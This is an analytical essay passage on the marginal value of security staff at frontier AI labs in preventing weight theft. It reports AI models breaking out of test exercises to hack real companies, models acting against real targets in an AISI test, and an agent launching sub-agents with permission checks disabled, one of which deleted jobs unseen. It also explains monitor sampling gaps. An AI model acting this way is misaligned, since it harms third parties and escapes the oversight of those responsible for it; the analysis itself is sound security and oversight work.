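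As a stolen model ages, the threat to the lab's lead fades more than the danger to the public. Nevo argued that a model that can help build a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out. If defenders can use the better model in the meantime, they can find and repair the software flaws that the old one can exploit, which makes stolen hacking skills somewhat less useful. Protecting people against a new virus is much harder than repairing software.

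### Chips and training methods

A thief needs computing power to use a stolen model, and China has much less of it than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images and a count of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combines this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. By this estimate, the site has the computing power of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the true figure could easily be half or nearly twice that. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

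Comparing single sites may exaggerate the national gap. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's chips to provide about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China is getting around US sanctions through the cloud") cites an estimate that foreign cloud services give China the equivalent of a million H100s, about twelve times the computing power of the Huawei site.

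A shortage of chips would mostly limit how widely a thief could use the model. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about twenty H100s just to hold its weights in memory, so 81,000 such chips could hold about 4,000 copies, each answering many requests at once. That is too few to serve the whole Chinese public, but plenty for an intelligence agency that wants to break into networks or search for flaws in cryptography. It would also be enough for a good deal of automated AI research.

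A shortage of chips may not stop a rival from training a frontier model either, if it knows how. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to OpenAI's proposal that labs pace their development. Faisal reports that, according to the post, better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than increases in computing power. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, fewer than outsiders had assumed.

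An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. By a rough estimate, the Huawei site could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks if it ran at 40 percent of its rated speed. This leaves out the experiments before a final run, which use most of a lab's computing power, and the difficulty of getting 100,000 chips to work together. But it suggests that China's leading companies lack Anthropic's methods more than they lack the chips for one training run. Those companies could gain more from the methods than from the weights, because the methods would also improve every later model.

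A lab's methods include how it prepares its training data as well as how it designs its models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public recipes and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, but if the same is true at large scale, a thief would want to know how a lab chooses and cleans its data, or to take the data itself.

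Stolen training methods are least useful to someone with few chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help very little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. A criminal gang couldn't use the methods for training a frontier model, but it could rent enough chips to run a finished one. So guarding the weights matters most against thieves who couldn't train such a model themselves, while a rich state or company might prefer to steal the methods.

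### Three kinds of thief

A rival state could do the widest range of harm, because it has the staff and chips to use a stolen model and can do so in secret. Anthropic describes a hacking group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group's software checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrote the malware until they no longer did. The group also stole a drone maker's complete software kit. Anthropic discovered this because the group was using its service, and could then cut the group off and share what it had learned. If a state ran its own copy of the weights, the lab would not see what the state was doing with them.

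A state could also use the model to catch up in AI. The earlier test in days assumed that the world would lose 180 days of preparation after a theft, which looks high for a model already on sale. A country four months behind would gain about 120 days on the leader. The world would lose that much time only if that country were going to build very powerful AI first. Otherwise the loss would come from the leader hurrying to stay ahead, and it might be much smaller. For an unreleased model that was good at AI research, 180 days could be too low.

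Criminals mostly want money, and they can already do a lot of harm with AI without stealing weights. Anthropic found suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters using Claude to break into companies. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work. One break-in took only hours to go from first access to bulk data theft. None of these attacks used Anthropic's strongest models. In August more than 100 companies warned that hospitals and water treatment plants had only months to prepare for cheap attacks like these, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

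Free models are good enough for many of these crimes. Epoch AI reports that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 created working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A gang with that option would gain less from a stolen frontier model than a state would. How much damage better models have done so far is also unclear. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Fable 5 launched. But this finding covers only a few months, when Fable's safeguards were working, and doesn't measure attacks on hospitals or power grids.

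Terrorists differ because they might want to kill as many people as possible. They are unlikely to break into a lab, but they could get the weights from a gang that sells its copy or a disgruntled employee who posts one online. If the model can give real help with a biological weapon, even a small chance of terrorists getting it could outweigh everything else in the calculation, and counting days lost would miss that harm. Otherwise, a terrorist with the stolen weights is not much more dangerous than one with a free model.

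A competing company would probably do the least direct harm. It would want to sell products and avoid lawsuits, so it would have reason to keep at least some safeguards. Much of the damage would be lost revenue for the original lab, a private loss that some critics of the labs would welcome. The public would suffer mainly if the competitor was more careless than the original lab, or if the theft made both companies rush. A company can also get much of the benefit through distillation, with less legal risk than breaking into a lab.

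This makes a single value for H misleading. A control that stops only industrial spies might protect the lab's profits more than the public. One that stops a state from stealing an unreleased model, or stops a model that could help design a weapon from being leaked online, prevents much greater harm.

### The costs of keeping weights closed

Some people think the public would be safer if more people had the weights of powerful models. AISI, which warns that releasing dangerous models creates an irreversible risk, also lists benefits of open weights. Users can run an open-weight model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own needs, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety research, including some of AISI's own.

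Open weights can help defenders too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos thinks the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly.

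The argument for open weights is mostly about what labs should choose to release. A spy who steals a model doesn't share it with hospitals or safety researchers. A lab with excellent security can still publish its weights, and can give defenders time to prepare before it does. The argument counts against security work only if secure labs become less willing to publish, or if someone would have leaked the stolen model to the public.

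The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. The Rupture Brief points out that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. The same companies have models that nobody outside can use or examine. If such models become powerful enough, good security could help a company or a government dominate everyone else, and outsiders might not know until it was too late.

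Theft is a bad remedy for this because it gives the model to whoever is best at stealing, probably another powerful state, and leaves everyone else as weak as before. Labs can let outsiders use and inspect a model without handing over a copy. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) notes that outside access spreads both power and information about what models can do. According to Faisal, Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside labs to check models that the public can't access. But these measures depend on labs agreeing to them or on laws that require them, and a company that wanted to misuse its power could refuse.

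Secrecy between states may also be dangerous. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage a rival's project, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. This deterrence works only if each side has a fairly good idea of what the other is building, and much of that knowledge would come from spying. If a lab kept out every foreign spy, a rival government might not know what the lab was building, and might attack too early out of fear.

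Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists, so they aren't arguing for weak security. A rival can learn roughly how capable a model is without taking a copy. An egress limit on the weights wouldn't prevent this, but sealed buildings and strict staff vetting would make it much harder. Governments could make up for the lost information by agreeing to inspections, or labs could publish more about their progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in late 2026. It is also doubtful that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace for long. A state might misjudge how close its rival was, or find that an attack on one data centre had barely delayed a project with backups in several others.

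## Can one more security employee change the outcome?

The expected harm a security employee prevents is the harm a theft would do multiplied by how much they reduce its probability. The earlier examples used a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, an invented figure. Nobody has measured the real one, and it must vary a great deal between jobs. It depends on how good the lab's security already is, what keeps it from being better, and who would do the work if this applicant didn't.

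### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates but not states. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

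Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint, but access could have changed the result in either direction, since reviewers might have found secret protections or exceptions to the company's controls unknown to outsiders. The complaint matters mainly for whether Anthropic fully meets SL3, because the company doesn't claim it can stop the strongest states.

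*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, says that Anthropic designed its protections for cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-day exploits are out of scope. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers. It also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls it lists, and readers can't tell which six.

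Other assessments are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. A former member of Anthropic's security team says in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the companies' security isn't good enough yet, but thinks they can solve the problem with some work. Thiergart estimates that most labs were still finishing SL2 in May 2025, so the two leading labs seem to have gained at most about one level in a year and a half.

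Smaller lapses also continue. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several models. The key worked for about two weeks on Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights.

Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect. It is using more data centres from more providers, some with less mature security than others. Attackers' tools are improving faster than defences, and thieves have more reason to steal the weights as the company blocks distillation. A lab that stopped improving its security would therefore fall behind. An employee who only helps it stay at SL3 still makes a theft less likely than it would otherwise be, even though the lab's rating doesn't change.

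### Who counts as an insider

People on the forum LessWrong have argued about whether Anthropic met its own security standard. Claude runs partly in other companies' data centres, including Amazon's and Google's. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate spies, and a critic argued that it couldn't protect them from the companies that own the machines. Those companies wouldn't need a state's backing or a new chain of zero-days to steal the weights. Anthropic's promise also didn't cover about ten non-state groups with exceptional hacking ability, but the critic thought that any list broad enough to include Amazon and Google would have far more than ten names.

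An Anthropic employee replied that the policy didn't cover this threat, and pointed to the May 2025 version, which excluded sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access to the systems that process the weights. On this reading, people at a cloud company can be sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic can't use the company's computers without giving the company some access.

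The critic answered that "insiders" plainly means Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. The policy refers to internal employees, and several other people who looked into it read it the same way. On Anthropic's reading, even the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind would count as insiders. The critic accepted that someone with access to the weights can still commit a breach, for example by using them without the usual logging. But hundreds of people outside Anthropic would have the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, and the policy wouldn't cover them.

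The critic has the better argument about the wording, because few readers would guess that a promise to stop corporate spies excludes the cloud companies, which are best placed to spy. But the exclusion is more defensible on practical grounds, as Anthropic argues, since current chips can't fully hide a model from whoever owns the machine. The cloud companies could also lose large contracts if caught stealing.

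An engineer working on confidential computing might narrow this gap at Anthropic, but more staff doing routine work wouldn't close it. The engineer would find it harder to insist on money or a delay, because the company never promised to reduce this danger.

### People, money or willingness

The value of one more security employee depends on whether labs are short of skilled people, unwilling to spend enough, or unwilling to slow their research.

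Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, blames spending at least in part. She sees a mismatch between what the labs say about the risks and what they spend on cybersecurity, and says that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. She has some connection to the scale in question, since RAND thanks her in its 2024 report for her contributions.

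Anthropic can afford more engineers. One percent of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 is about $100 million, which would pay a hundred engineers $1 million each for a year. Shielded buildings and redesigned chips would cost far more. But if a lab has fixed the number of security staff it will employ, a new hire mostly takes a place that somebody else would have filled. In that case, persuading or forcing the lab to raise the number would achieve more than applying.

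There is also evidence of a shortage of people. 80,000 Hours says that organisations working on AI safety lack security experience. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, shows that the company delayed one security project to make room for another. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of a set of ambitious experiments in stopping the best-resourced attackers from the middle of that month to the end of September, so that the same resources could go into a broad effort to fix ordinary weaknesses. Given how much money Anthropic had, it was more likely to be short of engineers and managers' attention than of cash.

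Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that the labs have been recruiting former intelligence staff, and that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about state-backed threats, says that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. People who have recruited or caught spies know things that few software engineers learn. If the labs lack that knowledge, another good cloud engineer won't provide it. Hiring from the CIA also leaves the government with less of the same expertise.

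Rosen's comments suggest that security depends on what the companies are willing to do. She says that better protection would require them to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta notes that these measures could slow model development. Labs seem more eager to urge other businesses to act quickly. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 other companies in a letter urging businesses to make defence against AI-enabled hacking "an immediate leadership priority", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026).

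If leaders won't accept the delay, most new employees can only improve the controls that leaders already tolerate. An engineer who makes a stricter control less disruptive could do much more. Anthropic has been building prototype research environments under extreme security to find out how much they reduce productivity. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had put off the matching physical protections "in favor of other work". Suppose managers expect isolation to slow research by 30 percent, and a handful of engineers show that it would slow research by only 5 percent. Those engineers might do more to protect the weights than a hundred colleagues who maintain existing systems.

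My reading of this evidence would be too neat if it picked a single cause.

Labs probably fix fewer ordinary weaknesses because they are short of security staff, and adopt fewer of the measures that would stop a state attacker because their leaders are reluctant and the necessary hardware is missing.

For ordinary weaknesses, it matters how soon they are fixed, as well as whether they are fixed. Anthropic says security depends on the weakest link, so it requires getting many small things right, and the company hopes to finish a strong majority of its list by July 2027. It also thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. An engineer who completes some of those fixes a few months sooner might protect a model when it is most worth stealing.

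### If someone else would take the job

If a good applicant turns a lab down, the lab will usually hire somebody else. The applicant's effect is therefore the difference between what they would do in the job and what that other person would do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer would stay for 24 months. Without them, the job would stay empty for three months, and then someone 80 percent as effective would do it for the other 21. The replacement would do the equivalent of 16.8 months of the engineer's work, so the engineer adds only 7.2 months, or 30 percent of their 24. If hiring the engineer makes a theft 0.1 percentage points less likely than leaving the job empty throughout, it makes a theft only 0.03 points less likely than hiring the replacement after the three-month gap. The expected gain in the earlier test would fall from 0.18 days to 0.054 days, or a little over an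 hour.

The replacement would also speed up AI development, for instance by helping the lab meet the security conditions for its next model. If the engineer's contribution to that speedup shrinks in the same proportion as the benefit, it falls from 0.05 days to 0.015. The job still does more good than harm, but the net gain drops from 0.13 days to about 0.04. Replaceability therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether a security job is harmful. It matters much more to someone choosing between that job and another in which they would be harder to replace.

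The two candidates may also differ in how much they improve security, even if both would speed the lab up by about the same amount. For example, one might refuse to waive a security control before a launch, while the other would approve the exception.

It also matters where the rejected candidate goes. If they take a security job at another lab, that lab benefits, so less is lost overall. The new hire's previous job matters too. Someone who leaves a bank to guard model weights adds a person to the field, but a move from Anthropic to OpenAI mostly shifts the shortage from one lab to the other.

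### Partial security against a state

Moving from SL2 to SL3 stops most criminals, who tend to have only a few ways in and can look for an easier target. Part of the way to SL5 may stop no state at all. Suppose that a state has five independent ways to get the weights, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and tries all of them:

| Ways in that the lab has closed | Chance that the state gets the weights | Reduction from closing the latest one |
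|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | – |
| 1 | 99.84% | 0.13 points |
| 2 | 99.2% | 0.64 points |
| 3 | 96% | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 80% | 16 points |
| 5 | 0% | 80 points |

Closing the first way to steal a model's weights might take a whole team a year, yet it barely reduces the chance of theft because attackers can still use the others. Closing the last one reduces that chance the most, but only because other people have already closed the rest.

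A better measure of early work is how much it improves the lab's chance of finishing. If one more engineer raises the chance of closing all five in time from 10 percent to 10.1 percent, the chance of theft falls by about 0.1 percentage points, the same as in the earlier examples. If the lab is never going to finish, the engineer does almost nothing to prevent theft by a state. Anyone offered a job on such a project could reasonably ask whether the company has ordered the chips and chosen the building.

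Even organisations with far more experience of espionage than any lab struggle to keep states out. US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI-powered tool called Artex to break into several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). This partly supports the view of the experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. But an agency's networks serve many people, whereas a lab could keep its weights in a small enclave with very few users.

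The table is also more pessimistic than reality. A state can run only a few top-priority operations at once, so if a lab can withstand a standard operation, the state must decide whether the lab's weights are worth a top-priority one.

On the other hand, a state that finds one lab too hard to steal from may steal a similar model from another. In that case, the extra engineer makes their own lab safer but may barely reduce the risk to the world.

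### When models find the flaws

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days during testing. Mythos Preview then found thousands. Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically to do this, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which help a model both repair and exploit flaws.

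RAND's experts gave their scores in 2024, when only the better-funded attackers could expect to find a zero-day. A criminal gang with a good AI model may now be able to do what used to take a state-sponsored group. Defences that met SL3 in 2024 might therefore fail against criminals in 2026, and a lab would have to improve them just to keep the same level of protection.

Labs have the strongest models first, so they can use them to look for flaws in their own systems before an attacker does. But someone still has to check each finding, write a fix and install it without breaking an experiment that has been running for weeks. If a model can find flaws faster than people can fix them, another employee adds a lot by fixing flaws but little by finding more.

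AI may take over some of the testing. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with people competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two, while the contests had taken weeks or months. These tests didn't involve protecting weights, but if automated testing works as well there, labs may need fewer human testers, or one engineer with such a tool may do the work of a team.

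AI agents also make new work for security staff. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. No monitoring system covered these agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the deletion was an honest mistake but has no record to confirm this. An engineer could have prevented it by removing the old instructions, but then nobody would have known that this work had made a difference.

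### The test escapes of summer 2026

In another example of a simple mistake with serious results, Claude models broke into real companies' computers during security exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. According to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), the same outside partner had built all four exercises in which models reached the open internet.

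Checking whether a test computer can reach the internet takes minutes, and preventing the break-ins didn't require a new chip or a shielded building. This is probably the best evidence that one more careful employee can matter. But that employee would have needed the authority to inspect a partner's systems and stop the tests.

Anthropic was also slow to notice. A 10 August letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, complained that the models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company discovered the incidents only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic reported three incidents in July. By September it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and counted four in total.

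Part of the reason is that Anthropic's monitor reads only 0.2 percent of the category of traffic in which the incidents occurred, according to ai.rud.is. Suppose a break-in involves 100 suspicious exchanges and the monitor recognises any that it reads. Reading 0.2 percent of the traffic would give it an 18 percent chance of catching at least one. Reading 5 percent would raise that chance to over 99 percent. One person who noticed the gap and got the rate raised could have made a large difference, though this would have required more computing power. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a monitor can fail to recognise a suspicious exchange that it reads.

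A separate test shows that careful configuration is not always enough. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with internet access switched on. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Because the internet access was deliberate, the testers needed a way to stop the models while they were running.

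Anthropic has since reported that it monitors more thoroughly, has hardened its training and test environments, and makes partners meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Checking that the partners comply adds work for a security team that was already choosing between projects. None of these incidents involved stolen weights, but they are evidence about how well labs do simple security work, which is where one more employee helps most.

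### What the law requires

The law gives security staff some support but leaves the most important decisions to the labs. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. It doesn't specify how strong an attacker the protection must withstand. Developers must report certain critical incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly stole a model, the lab might not have to report it under that rule.

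The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Its voluntary code of practice asks companies to state which attackers they mean to stop, and expects these to include insiders and non-state outsiders. This standard is close to SL3, which the two leading American labs have roughly reached.

A rule that a company writes for itself can still help its security staff. An engineer who objects to an exception can say that it would break the law. But the rule's effect depends heavily on how its terms are defined, as the dispute over insiders shows, and a company that expects to miss a requirement can write a looser one.

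Letters from Congress have less force. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

If a law set a firm minimum for security, as Neuberger seems to want, every lab would have to fill its security posts whatever its leaders thought. Any one applicant would then be easier to replace at a lab that could find enough people. But if the minimum were SL4, all the labs would need experienced staff at once, and there may not be enough qualified people. In that case, someone who trained for the work now would contribute more than someone who only moved between labs.
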